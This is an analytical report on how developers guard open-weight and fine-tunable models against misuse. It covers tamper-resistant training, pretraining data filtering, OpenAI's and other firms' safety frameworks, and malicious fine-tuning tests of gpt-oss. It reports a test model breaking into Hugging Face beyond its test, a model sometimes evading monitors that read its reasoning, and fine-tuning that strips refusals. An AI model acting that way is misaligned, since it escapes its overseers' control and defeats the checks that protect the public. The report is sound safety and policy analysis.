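Someone who downloads a model can avoid all of these defences. Tamper-resistant training tries to protect the weights themselves, by preparing a model for harmful fine-tuning before its release. Tamirisa and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2024. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain how it works. The developer repeatedly simulates a short attack, in which it fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples. It then measures how strongly the attacked copy prefers harmful answers to refusals, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights *θ* that minimise

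E[harm(attack(*θ*))] + *λ* × loss(*θ*).

The first term is the model's average harmfulness after an attack drawn from the developer's collection. The second term, weighted by *λ*, penalises any loss of ordinary ability.

The formula also shows the method's weakness. It averages over only the attacks that the developer thought to simulate, but an attacker can try many others until one works. Qi and colleagues disputed the durability of such defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). O'Brien and colleagues, summarising the evidence, write that Tamirisa's method struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. They add that several hundred training updates or fewer could consistently undo the tamper-resistant methods that existed by 2025. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues found that simple, well-known attacks without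 fine-tuning raised the success rate against models with two of these defences from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

These methods try to make the model's knowledge hard to reach but leave most of it in the weights. Developers have also tried to delete specific knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. The Frontier Model Forum reports that targeted fine-tuning on a small dataset may bring the knowledge back, and that a model may also reconstruct it from related facts it still has.

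### Removing dangerous material before training

An attacker cannot uncover a dangerous fact that a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all the text and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others. Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A more selective version used a classifier to restore harmless documents in the final stage. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

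The researchers measured knowledge with a public set of harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects relevant to biological weapons, such as virology and genetic engineering. Many of the questions are easy to guess, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers removed the most guessable ones. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not reduce their performance on unrelated subjects.

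The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 updates and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the existing post-training defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid the post-training defences but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

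Each of these attacks took only about 17 hours, and an attacker could continue for longer. But O'Brien and colleagues argue that suitable data would be harder to get than computing time. The public questions and accompanying texts, which are only a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to produce. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, though the researchers acknowledge that little is known about how much of it an attacker would need. Someone with the expertise to write it would also gain less from the model.

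The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied. They did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. A person who can find the abstract can also read it, which limits the added risk, but a model may help by explaining and combining what it finds, especially if it can search the web. A post-training method that disrupts the model's processing of harmful material prevented it from using the abstracts, but further fine-tuning undid this protection. No defence or combination of defences tested withstood both fine-tuning and supplied information.

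Filtering also seems to work against harmful knowledge but not harmful propensities. O'Brien and colleagues found that another project's models, trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed, did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that a model needs precise facts from a few documents to help with a pathogen, but can be abusive or compliant without special knowledge.

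The largest uncertainty is whether the result holds for much more capable models. Even the unfiltered model answered only about half of the original questions correctly. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may combine separately harmless pieces of knowledge into a dangerous ability, and a stronger model should be better at this. Filtering also removes useful knowledge, because some of the biology that helps someone modify a pathogen also helps others develop vaccines. Large developers have nevertheless begun to filter their data, as OpenAI did with material on biological threats for gpt-oss.

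Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried data removal on a far larger model and in a different field. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material related to hacking but kept general coding skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, while a similar version trained without the removal scored 90.5%. The Next Web reported that the model's predecessor scored 33%. The removal therefore took away only 9.5 of the 57.5 percentage points the new model would have gained over its predecessor.

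The effect may have been small partly because Moonshot acted late, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed the material from mid-training, a late stage of pretraining that uses more specialised text, and from the reinforcement learning tasks. Hacking ability is also probably harder to remove than knowledge of pathogens, because much of it is ordinary programming skill used for a hostile purpose. The scores describe the model before any fine-tuning by users, and fine-tuning it on hacking tasks might recover some or all of the difference.

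Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability. This is a standard of marginal risk, and a model can meet it while being far more dangerous than any model of a year earlier. A developer with a fixed capability threshold could rely on a reduction of this size only if the model were just above the threshold.

### Which safeguards could justify access to a dangerous model

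Above a capability threshold, a safeguard has to work against a patient attacker who knows about it. For hosted fine-tuning, monitoring the model in use comes closest to meeting that standard, because the host can improve the monitor after each failure and cut off the customer. Auditing is a useful second layer, particularly when an attacker can't just open another account. If audits missed 44% of malicious jobs and a monitor then missed 3% of the harmful requests to the remaining models, only about 1% would escape both. This assumes that the two fail independently, but a good disguise might well defeat both. In tests by Li and colleagues, defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another, so a host would have to test its layers together, against people trying to beat them. Classifiers on the training data and added safety examples reduce accidents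 and casual misuse, but they are too easy to get around to justify offering a model that could help cause mass casualties.

On present evidence, tamper-resistant training cannot justify an open-weight release. Removing data from training might justify one when the danger depends on specialised knowledge, because it could keep a generally capable model below the threshold in biology. The developer would have to show that the model stayed below that threshold after a serious attempt to train the knowledge back in, and with the documents and search tools a real user would have.

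## What developers' written policies say about thresholds and fine-tuning

Most developers' safety frameworks require adequate safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability threshold, but they have no rule that closes fine-tuning at that point. The developer judges which forms of access the safeguards can support. OpenAI's main framework mentions fine-tuning in four places, which together show how such a policy works.

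### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. In each area, a model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. It has Critical capability if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. The table paraphrases the definitions for biology and cybersecurity.

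| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, completes the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention |
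| Cybersecurity | Removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal |

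For biology, the thresholds depend on whom the model helps as well as on the information it can provide. A model would meet the High definition if it enabled a novice to make a known pathogen, but not if it only helped a trained virologist with one. A model can have High capability even if free models now offer a novice the same help, because OpenAI compares it with what people could do in 2021, before such models existed.

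Before releasing a model with High capability, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For Critical capability, it must also have them during development, and it promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. This process does not automatically end access to fine-tuning at either threshold.

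### OpenAI's provisions on fine-tuning

OpenAI's policy requires it to review a model again if it changes the conditions of use so much that earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. The policy's examples include enabling fine-tuning and releasing the weights. Approval of a model for chat therefore does not automatically extend to fine-tuning. However, OpenAI needs no new review if it concludes that the earlier reports already cover fine-tuned versions. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases.

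Under a second provision, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, aiming to measure what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI also adapts the tests to the access people will have, for example by fine-tuning the model before releasing its weights, as it did with gpt-oss. The framework does not mention the same precaution for hosted fine-tuning, although hosted customers can also train a model on specialised data. Testing a version that does not refuse reveals capabilities the model already has, but not those it could gain from such data. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use.

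The provision closest to a rule about who may fine-tune is in an appendix on safeguards. OpenAI describes three kinds of argument that a model with High capability is safe enough to release:

- Malicious users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, for example because it reliably refuses (robustness).
- Monitoring will stop such users before they cause an unacceptable amount of harm.
- The people who receive access will not misuse it (trust-based access).

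In an appendix to its policy, OpenAI lists examples of safeguards based on trust, including checks on customers' identity and conditions that vary between users, such as rate limits, access to fine-tuning and the release of weights. OpenAI could therefore let everyone chat with a model but only vetted customers fine-tune it. The appendix is only illustrative, so OpenAI is not obliged to do this.

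Fine-tuning affects each of these arguments differently. Robustness usually depends on the model refusing harmful requests, and a customer can remove those refusals by fine-tuning. To rely on robustness anyway, OpenAI would have to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, which the appendix also lists as a measure. Monitoring can still protect a hosted model if the monitor can detect harmful content that the customer has trained the model to disguise. Vetting customers can also protect a hosted model, but if they receive the weights, it works only if every recipient keeps them private.

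In effect, OpenAI could justify an open release of a model with High capability only by showing that the danger would not return after retraining, or by arguing that other models already pose the same risk. The security rules also weigh against open release, because they require strict limits on access to such models. But the framework never prohibits such a release outright, and the appendix lists releasing weights as one possible condition of access.

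The policy is much looser below the High threshold. A footnote covers models that OpenAI creates by fine-tuning, compressing or distilling a model below High (distilling means using it to train a smaller model). These ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. The footnote refers to models that "we" fine-tune, and it is unclear whether that includes training jobs that OpenAI runs for customers. If it does, a customer could fine-tune a model that was just short of the threshold without any new safeguards. Such a model is also the easiest to push over the threshold with specialised data, and OpenAI would notice only if it tested the result.

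These provisions leave most of the decision to OpenAI's judgement of whether its safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, describes version 2 as clearly better than the original but criticizes it for generally not specifying a level of assurance for safeguards. This gap is serious for hosted fine-tuning because the framework gives no figure for judging whether an auditor that misses many malicious jobs, like the one Egler and colleagues tested, would be enough for a model with High capability, alone or combined with monitoring.

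### When a rival releases a comparable model

OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its safeguards in a capability area if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

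The condition that OpenAI remain more protective would affect hosted fine-tuning and open weights differently. Suppose a rival published the weights of a model with High capability in biology. OpenAI could plausibly offer hosted fine-tuning of a similar model, because even imperfect screening and monitoring would give more protection than the rival's release. It would have more trouble justifying a release of its own weights, since users could remove the safeguards from both models. OpenAI would have to point to a lasting difference, such as having removed dangerous material from the data before training.

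The clause changes the required safeguards, not the threshold. Because OpenAI measures biological capability against the tools available in 2021, its model would still count as High after the rival's release. Outsiders could therefore see any relaxation of safeguards more easily than if OpenAI had redefined what counts as dangerous. Even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause, its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient.

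### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's new *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into three tiers in each of three areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control over an AI system. It sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. In biology, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. The cybersecurity tiers also follow those definitions closely, although Tier 2 adds that the model must substantially help small organisations. The new framework covers much smaller disasters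 than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

OpenAI's policy has no provision on customer fine-tuning. The closest provision covers models subject to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI will update its safety report on such a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for instance because further post-training has materially changed the model's capabilities. Fine-tuning is a kind of post-training, so one could read this to include customers' models. But each customer changes only a private copy, and OpenAI doesn't commit to assessing each copy. A copy that no longer refused harmful requests might not trigger an update anyway, since its capabilities could be the same as before.

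### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designated its new Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model at that level. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, a widely used browser component. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

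In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. It designated Astra as Critical without publishing an update. Instead, it said that the model's safeguards had to prevent malicious users from attacking well-defended systems, and to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took without authorisation. In the meantime, OpenAI had paused some frontier training for two weeks and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Critics could reasonably ask whether this amounted to the halt in development that the framework describes.

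OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's broad release on 3 September, two days after the designation. Reaching the highest threshold therefore did not keep Astra from the public, but it affected which of the model's abilities people could use. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive use. Accounts that OpenAI considered higher risk were refused a broader range of requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities.

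Neither of OpenAI's posts on the release mentions customer fine-tuning, but the safeguards they describe suggest why it would be hard to offer. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques. If fine-tuning weakens Astra's refusals as easily as it weakened those of earlier models, a customer could undo much of that improvement.

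Fine-tuning might also make monitoring less effective. OpenAI found that Astra, when testers told it to, could sometimes evade monitors that read its written reasoning. A customer with fine-tuning access might be able to train the model to do this more reliably. OpenAI's other classifiers, which read the model's internal activity, may be harder to evade. Youstra and colleagues' results with probes suggest this, but they tested a much weaker model.

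### The revision of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI had already concluded that it needed to change the framework because of the preliminary evidence about Astra and an incident in July 2026. In that incident, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of its hacking ability. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework and described a need for an approach that would extend beyond it.

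Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The same mistake could undermine any rule that ties safeguards to measured capability. If a developer's tests wrongly place a model below the threshold, the developer may open fine-tuning without the safeguards its own policy would require.

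OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, on every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored, though this varied widely. The requirement applies to OpenAI's own research, but the figure gives some idea of how much careful supervision might add to the price of a hosted fine-tuning service.

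Later announcements also focus on how OpenAI trains and releases its own models. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify its practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before its release to customers. As access widens, OpenAI relies less on confining the model and more on the model's alignment and the controls around it. Customer fine-tuning does not fit this sequence well, because it can weaken a model's alignment after the last review.

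OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, proposed a different kind of threshold. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond each one. OpenAI favoured measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. This measure might work for deciding when to slow the training of more powerful models. Like a compute threshold, though, it would probably be a poor guide to fine-tuning, because removing a model's refusals might hardly change it.

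Version 2 still appears to be the latest published edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's written policy on fine-tuning therefore dates from April 2025, before the company had treated any model as having High capability in cybersecurity.

### Other developers' frameworks

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which also covers Google DeepMind's models, uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Google sets each level by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. If a model is below every level, Google considers its severe risks low enough for release. If a model reaches a level for misuse, Google prepares a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate degree.

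In that argument, Google considers the scale of a release and says that a small private deployment may pose substantially less risk than a public one. This reasoning would allow Google to offer fine-tuning of a dangerous model to a few selected customers. Google also considers whether other companies' public models have the same capability and weaker safeguards. Unlike OpenAI's clause on rivals, the passage does not require Google to stay more protective than those companies.

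Google accepts that openly releasing a model's weights may let people remove any safeguards, but it leaves room to do so even for a model above a threshold. Its criteria normally call for strong security to prevent theft of the weights, though Google can accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. Under the criteria, Google also assesses separately whether deployment safeguards are adequate. It could not rely on monitoring or account bans once people had downloaded the weights, so this assessment would depend heavily on what similar models were already available.

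The acceptance criteria do not mention customer fine-tuning. Google reassesses later versions of a model if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. As with OpenAI's legal framework, a version that is only more willing to help with dangerous requests might not trigger a new assessment.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a biological threshold similar to OpenAI's High. They required stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic tested models without their safety training and considered what a realistic attacker could gain from fine-tuning. Under the policy, fine-tuning was therefore mainly a reason to test more thoroughly.

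Meta's first Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, had the clearest consequence for public access. Meta would not release a model that significantly helped someone towards a catastrophic attack until it had reduced the risk to a moderate level. If a model would uniquely enable such an attack, Meta would stop developing it. Meta was still publishing the weights of its main models at the time, so a decision not to release a model also prevented the public from fine-tuning it. The word "uniquely" made Meta's highest threshold depend on what other tools could do, whereas OpenAI kept its baseline fixed at 2021.

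Amazon and Microsoft published frameworks in the same month. Amazon committed not to deploy a model above its thresholds without appropriate safeguards, and it listed training models to resist malicious fine-tuning by customers among its existing safeguards. Researchers have easily defeated tamper-resistant training, so this would be weak protection for a model above a threshold unless Amazon also screened customers and monitored their use. Microsoft rated models from low to critical risk and required mitigations before deploying those in the top two categories.

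The table compares the policies that bear most directly on fine-tuning, including the 2026 framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI.

| Framework | Threshold | Consequence for access | Treatment of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | High and Critical | Sufficient safeguards before release, and during development for Critical | Can trigger a new review; access may vary by user |
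| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Tiers 2 and 3, close to High and Critical | No deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable | No provision for customers; further post-training can trigger a new report |
| Google (2025) | Critical Capability Levels | Safety case before external release | Not in the acceptance criteria, which allow for open weights if benefits outweigh risks |
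| Anthropic (2025) | Significant help to people with basic training in making weapons of mass casualty | Stronger safeguards before release | Part of testing what an attacker could achieve |
| Meta (February 2025) | Significant help towards a catastrophic attack | No release until the risk is moderate | Withholding the weights also prevents public fine-tuning |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Critical capability thresholds | No deployment without appropriate safeguards | Training meant to resist malicious fine-tuning |
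| Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026) | Lower for open-weight than for hosted models | Earlier action for open-weight models | Counts the cost and expertise needed to fine-tune large models as a limit on misuse |

Concordia AI and Z.AI consider the form of access when they set thresholds, whereas OpenAI and Google consider it when they judge safeguards. Both approaches can lead to the same decision about a model, but a lower threshold for open weights requires the developer to start safety work earlier, before anyone has argued that the benefits of release outweigh the risks. OpenAI's and Google's approach adapts more easily to new safeguards and to new evidence about other models. However, an outsider who knows that a model has crossed a threshold still cannot tell whether the company will let customers fine-tune it.

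## Tests that fine-tune a model for harm before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can estimate how dangerous an attacker could make the model by fine-tuning it for harm. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) called the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They kept the altered models private and described the training only in outline to avoid helping attackers. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly estimated harms by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

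### The assumed attacker

The result of such a test depends on how capable an attacker the developer assumes. Wallace and colleagues assumed a group with technical expertise, good systems for reinforcement learning, a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and the ability to collect specialised data. The group could do a lot of further training but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This attacker is much stronger than those in the early experiments on refusals, where a successful attack cost less than a dollar.

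OpenAI's researchers simulated an attacker by fine-tuning gpt-oss with the company's most effective reinforcement learning methods. They removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. They also gave it extra training in biology and in cybersecurity to make it as capable as possible in each field. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because they considered gpt-oss far from the High threshold there and doubted that a little more training would change that.

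Removing the refusals was easy. The altered model refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its general ability, as measured by tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Dombrowski and colleagues had found similar results in Llama models. OpenAI's case for releasing the weights therefore depended on how capable the altered model was.

### Results in biology

The researchers trained the model to search the web while working on biology problems. They then gave it four internal tests and compared it with a version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 that did not refuse, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

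| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
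| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing failures in unpublished laboratory procedures | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Lower | Clearly higher |

On the Gryphon test, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version outscored the experts, so the released version's scores would have been misleading. The altered version scored below the experts on the two tests of laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically to find errors in such procedures. Most of the overall improvement came from removing refusals and adding web browsing.

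OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, on four tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The finding that gpt-oss stayed below o3 in biology therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's internal tests.

The researchers also checked whether limiting gpt-oss's biology training had made it safer. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. OpenAI's hosted model o4-mini had similar general ability, but OpenAI had not halved those datasets for it. After the researchers removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the halving seemed to make little difference.

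This does not contradict the results of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models had almost no knowledge of biological threats. Half of a large dataset may still contain most of the important facts, since a fact that appears in many documents will usually remain after some of them are removed. The comparison was also imprecise because gpt-oss and o4-mini differed in more than their biology data. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers might likewise gain little at first by training gpt-oss on more biology text. But they did not test this, and elsewhere they list restoring the filtered-out documents as a way an attacker might get better results than they did.

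### Results in cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on a few hundred capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for testing. The altered model scored slightly higher on these than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and both scored below o3. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, where an attacker has to chain several steps together. Every model, including o3, scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints.

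Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small gain. The original model never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Web browsing had helped in biology but was of little use here. The model didn't try browsing in 74% of attempts, and browsing produced useful information in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, trouble with tools and abandoning promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on skills like these, and brief training in hacking did not fix the remaining weaknesses.

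Other methods of improving the model's performance added no more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts could add more, and the researchers estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges with 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching publicly available code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live system would probably attract attention.

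GLM-5.3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.AI, suggests that further training can improve hacking ability much more than it did for gpt-oss. Z.AI built the model on the same base as its predecessor and attributed the improvement to post-training, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). The training included practice at finding vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Z.AI may have spent far more than OpenAI's imagined attacker could afford, but its result is a reason not to treat the small gain for gpt-oss as a general limit on what fine-tuning can add.

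### How OpenAI used o3 as a yardstick

None of these tests could directly establish whether the altered gpt-oss had reached High capability, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI therefore compared it with o3, which the company had already judged to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity. If the altered gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should also be below High.

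To estimate marginal risk, OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those models already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not substantially advance it. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

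The argument from o3 is reasonable, but its conclusion about biology might have been wrong if the researchers had underestimated the altered model by even a few points. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and reviewed OpenAI's method, described o3 as close to the High threshold. The model had exceeded the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. By the time OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer hosted product, as High in biology.

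OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that they could have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss could become with fine-tuning. Their training sets were fairly small and left out some important skills, such as exploiting previously unknown flaws in real software. The models worked with basic tools, although other researchers have got better results from systems that divide a task among several AI agents. Attackers also have more time than a developer preparing a release. The weights of gpt-oss will remain available as training methods and tools improve, so a test with the best methods of 2025 can't set a permanent upper limit on the model's capabilities.

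The researchers also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss. They therefore underestimated how dangerous those models could become and exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to the existing risk. A fairer comparison would probably have made the release look safer. It would not have changed whether the altered gpt-oss was below High, because that depends on the model's own ability.

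The comparison with rivals also becomes less reliable when developers repeat it. Suppose each new open-weight model scores four points higher than the best one before it. Every developer could accurately report a small marginal risk, yet after five releases the best score would have risen by 20 points and might have crossed a threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers consider absolute risk too.

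Comparing each model with o3 would prevent such a gradual rise, because o3's scores stay the same. But this comparison can only clear models that do no better than o3. It cannot show how much more capable than o3 a model could be before reaching High, and many open-weight models are now well beyond the level of gpt-oss. Their developers need either a newer reference model that someone has carefully judged safe or direct evidence of what people could do with the developers' own models.

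### METR's review

In October 2025, METR published its review of OpenAI's method. Its reviewers had seen an early draft of the research, a detailed description of the training data, and records of preliminary tests on o4-mini. OpenAI had asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, six of which it considered urgent, before OpenAI ran the tests on gpt-oss.

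By METR's assessment, OpenAI carried out five of the six urgent recommendations:

- It corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' performance, and tested them all again.
- It added training data that more closely resembled the ProtocolQA test.
- It measured whether more computation at the time of answering improved the scores.
- It stated its assumptions about the attacker's computing power, expertise and data.
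- It reported results for a version that had only had its refusals removed.

METR's remaining urgent recommendation was that OpenAI explain what would make a model High. OpenAI replied that it judges this holistically, considering test results, possible threats and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. METR therefore counted the recommendation as only partly addressed.

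The most serious gap in OpenAI's case is that outside readers can check whether the altered gpt-oss scored below o3, but not why OpenAI rated o3 below High or how much higher o3 would have had to score to be rated High. A secret threshold that the company set in advance still gives some protection against changing the standard to suit a result, but outsiders have to take the company's word that it kept to the threshold.

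OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's figures add up to eight. The difference may come from the one recommendation that OpenAI partly addressed. OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven proposals for drawing more ability out of the model, but only two of its six proposals for additional tests. The review therefore did more to improve the simulated attack than to widen the range of dangers OpenAI measured.

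OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the weights. METR also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or the possibility that a biology company would retrain the model extensively for legitimate reasons and then publish the result. The reviewers worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. At OpenAI's request, they removed a reference to differences between the early draft and the published research. METR said its conclusions did not change.

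### Comparable tests of later models

Few other developers seem to have reported a test like OpenAI's. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models from 2025, each from a different organisation. Only the documentation for gpt-oss mentioned testing the model after deliberate tampering. Other developers may have run such tests without reporting them, but outsiders could not use unreported results to judge the release.

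The closest example of such a test in 2026 came from Thinking Machines, an American AI company that published the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small in July. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on cyberattacks. The company found that the altered versions provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) likewise concludes that Inkling did not add materially to what open-weight models already offered.

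This test was narrower than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes removing refusals, but not training the models to become better at biology or hacking. The test is still useful, since removing refusals accounted for much of the improvement in OpenAI's biology test. But the company gives no scores for the altered models, so readers cannot tell how close those models came to a dangerous level. It also judged them against other open-weight models rather than a fixed threshold, which leaves the problem of gradual increases unsolved. Thinking Machines accepts that matching existing models is not enough on its own, and says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

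Meta decided not to run such a test on its Code World Model, an open-weight programming model with 32 billion weights. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that Meta assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This is a weak reason to leave out fine-tuning, since non-experts can use the altered models that experts share. Wallace and colleagues noted that many open-weight models already had public versions with refusals removed.

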